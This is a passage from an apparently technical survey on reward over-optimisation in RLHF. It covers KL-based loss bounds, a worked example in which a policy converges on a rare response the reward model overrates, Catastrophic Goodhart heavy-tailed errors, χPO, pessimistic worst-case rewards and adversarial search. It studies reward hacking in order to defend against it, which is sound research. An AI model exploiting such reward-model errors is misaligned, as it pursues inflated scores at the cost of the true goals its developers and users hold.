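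A bound on ranking loss requires a ball around the distribution of whole comparisons. If annotators would still judge any given pair the same way, the KL divergence between the old and new comparisons comes only from the change in responses. It is k if one response in each pair comes from the policy, and 2k if both do. When both do, the radius for signed feature differences (preferred minus rejected) is 2s√k, where s now describes the tails of those differences.

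If feature differences have length at most 1, s is at most 1. Take a linear reward model with ‖θ‖ = 2 and an average loss of 0.4. With s = 1, a shift of only about 0.005 nats raises the bound on its loss to 0.69, the loss of a model that has learned nothing. Choosing the better of two responses shifts the distribution by about 0.19 nats. If s were 0.05, the bound would reach 0.69 at about 2.1 nats. The sample can show that s is too small, because s must be at least the standard deviation in every direction, but it can't prove that the tails are light enough.

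For this argument to apply to a deployed policy, four other conditions must hold:

- **The reference model wrote the training responses.** Mandal and colleagues note that developers may measure the KL penalty from a different model than the one that generated the preference data. The ball then has the wrong centre.
- **The developer limits k itself.** Choosing β only limits k indirectly. Moving k nats costs βk, which can't exceed the gain in score, so k is at most 2/β if scores differ by at most 2. With β = 0.1, this allows 20 nats.
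- **Prompts and judgements stay the same.** Any change in users requires a larger radius.
- **The radius includes sampling error**, as it must for any shift.

A developer could also directly limit the Wasserstein distance between the trained model and the reference model, as Zhu and colleagues describe for other policy-training problems. Unlike a KL limit, this would allow responses that the reference model would never write, as long as they are similar enough to ones it would write.

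### Low ranking loss, large loss of reward

Suppose ordinary responses all have a true reward of 0 and the reward model scores them correctly. One response in a million has a true reward of −5, but the reward model gives it a score of 10. A dataset of 10,000 comparisons has about a 2% chance of including it. The table shows the best policy under the KL penalty at different values of β. The last column gives the reward model's average loss on pairs of responses from that policy, minus the lowest attainable loss.

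| Policy | KL divergence | Share of bad responses | Average true reward | Excess ranking loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0 | 0.0001% | 0.00 | 0.00002 |
| β = 1 | 0.19 | 2.2% | −0.11 | 0.42 |
| β = 0.7 | 7.8 | 62% | −3.1 | 4.7 |
| β = 0.5 | 13.8 | 99.8% | −5.0 | 0.04 |
| β = 0.25 | 13.8 | almost 100% | −5.0 | almost 0 |

The reward model's excess loss is tiny on the reference model's responses, large when the policy mixes good and bad responses, and tiny when the policy gives almost only bad ones. At β = 0.25, nearly every comparison is between two copies of the same bad response, and every reward model has the same loss on such a comparison. Retraining on these comparisons would hardly change the reward model, so this is close to a performatively stable point. Comparing the policy's responses with the reference model's would reveal the error, because the excess loss would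 be about 9.9.

The logistic loss also changes little when the reward model exaggerates the gap between two responses. If one response is truly 5 points better and the reward model scores it 10 points better, the average loss on that comparison rises by only 0.027. But at β = 1, the extra 5 points multiply the policy's odds of choosing that response over the other by 148.

If no response's score is wrong by more than e, the policy with the highest average score has an average true reward within 2e of the best. A low average ranking loss does not guarantee such a limit on the error, because a large error on a rare response barely affects the average.

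### Heavy-tailed reward errors

A distribution is heavy-tailed if extreme values become rare more slowly than under any exponential distribution. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that if scores under the reference model are heavy-tailed, there are policies with arbitrarily high average scores and arbitrarily small KL divergence from that model. If the heavy tail comes from errors in the scores and the true reward has light tails, such policies may be no better than the reference model.

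The proof increases the probability of an extremely high score by a tiny amount. If the chance of a score above t is 1/t², a score above one million has probability 10⁻¹². Raising that probability to 10⁻⁵ increases the average score by at least 10 but adds less than 0.0002 nats of KL divergence. A KL limit can't prevent this. Because the tail condition fails, no transport inequality can hold for a distance under which the score has a bounded slope.

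Light-tailed errors are less dangerous if they are independent of the true reward. Kwa and colleagues prove that the true reward then grows without limit as β goes to zero, provided that the true reward is unbounded and the scores have a continuous distribution. But independence matters as much as light tails. Scores in the table above never exceed 10, and the policy still fails because the reward model overrates a bad response.

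Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models for heavy tails, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. Starling's scores were approximately normal on 16,000 sequences written by Llama 7B-chat. On random text, the Pythia model's scores also looked light-tailed, though Starling's result was ambiguous. These results suggest that the models' errors have light tails too, but Kwa and colleagues doubt that these errors are independent of the true reward. They also warn that future reward models could have heavier tails.

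### A stronger penalty for poor coverage

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that the KL penalty does too little to discourage responses that the data cover poorly. They measure coverage with

C(π) = E_π[π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)]

which is one plus the chi-squared divergence from the reference model. For the policy at β = 0.5 in the table, the KL divergence is 13.8, but C is about a million.

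Coverage links error on the training distribution to error under the policy. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality,

average error under π ≤ √(C(π) × mean squared error under π_ref)

In the example, the mean squared error under the reference model is 0.000225. Multiplying this by a million and taking the square root gives 15, almost exactly the average error under the policy.

Their method, chi-squared preference optimisation (χPO), changes one line of DPO. DPO represents a reward as β log ρ, up to a constant for each prompt, where ρ is the ratio π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x). χPO combines the two penalties and uses β(ρ + log ρ) instead, so a very large ratio requires a very large reward. With the scores in the example and β = 0.5, the bad response's share would be about 18 in a million instead of 99.8%. The drawback is that a rare response that truly deserved a score of 10 would have the same small share.

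Huang and colleagues prove that the number of comparisons χPO needs to match any given policy grows with that policy's own coverage coefficient. Methods without this kind of caution generally need the data to cover every policy that training could reach. Since the reference model has a coefficient of 1, χPO should never do much worse than it. The theorem assumes the Bradley-Terry model and bounded rewards, and it doesn't guarantee that χPO will find a good policy that the data barely cover.

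Huang and colleagues present χPO as a form of pessimism, the principle that a policy should rely on a reward only as far as the data support it. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao had already proved a similar guarantee for linearly parameterised policies. Another proposal adds an imitation term to DPO, but Huang and colleagues show that its guarantee fails without a convexity condition that language models don't satisfy. They also prove that no method can have a single-policy guarantee under general preferences, for instance when annotators prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. For general preferences, they offer an iterative version of χPO that requires a stronger coverage condition.

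### The worst case over reward models

A more direct form of pessimism, already described as a defence against corrupted comparisons, trains the policy on the least favourable reward in a plausible set R:

max over π of min over r in R of { E_π[r] − E_ref[r] }

If R contains the true reward, the policy's true gain over the reference model is at least this minimum, however far the policy has moved. The guarantee applies to the policy's reward rather than the loss on comparisons, so a low average loss isn't enough to make a bad policy look good.

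For a linear reward, R can be a confidence region around the estimated weights. The minimum reward over R is then the estimated reward minus a penalty that grows as the policy changes features that rarely differed in the comparisons. A Wasserstein estimate only shrinks the weights of such features, which doesn't help if a feature's true weight is negative and its estimate is already zero. The pessimistic policy would avoid changing that feature in either direction.

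R is hard to choose. Mandal and colleagues raise this objection to a method by Fisch and colleagues that optimises over a class of target rewards. An ensemble of separately trained reward models can serve as R, but its members may share an error if their training data lacked the relevant responses. Sahu and Wells describe another method, AdvPO, which estimates uncertainty from the reward model's final-layer features. It can miss an overrated response whose features resemble those of ordinary responses.

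### Fresh comparisons and adversarial search

Collecting new judgements of the policy's responses improves coverage where the policy has moved. Huang and colleagues report that this online approach reduces over-optimisation but call it costly and often impractical. The new judgements matter more than the new responses. In robust REBEL, for example, a fixed reward model scores the new pairs, so any response it overrates stays overrated. To avoid the ties in the table, the developer should also include comparisons between the policy's responses and the reference model's.

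In adversarial training of the reward model, the developer searches for responses with suspiciously high scores before the policy learns to produce them, asks annotators to compare them with ordinary responses, and retrains the reward model on the results. In the example, a few such comparisons would correct an error that 10,000 random ones would probably miss. This extends coverage to the responses that the search finds, but gives no guarantee about the others.

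The search also has to find responses that a policy could plausibly write. Kwa and colleagues used an automated search to find token sequences that Starling scored highly. The best sequence they found scored about 2 points above the average and was extremely unlikely under Llama. A policy that used this sequence in 1% of its responses would have a KL divergence of about 13 nats from the reference model and would raise its average score by less than 0.03. Policy training can reach higher scores at the same KL divergence, so a developer who relied on this search alone could miss the errors that matter most.
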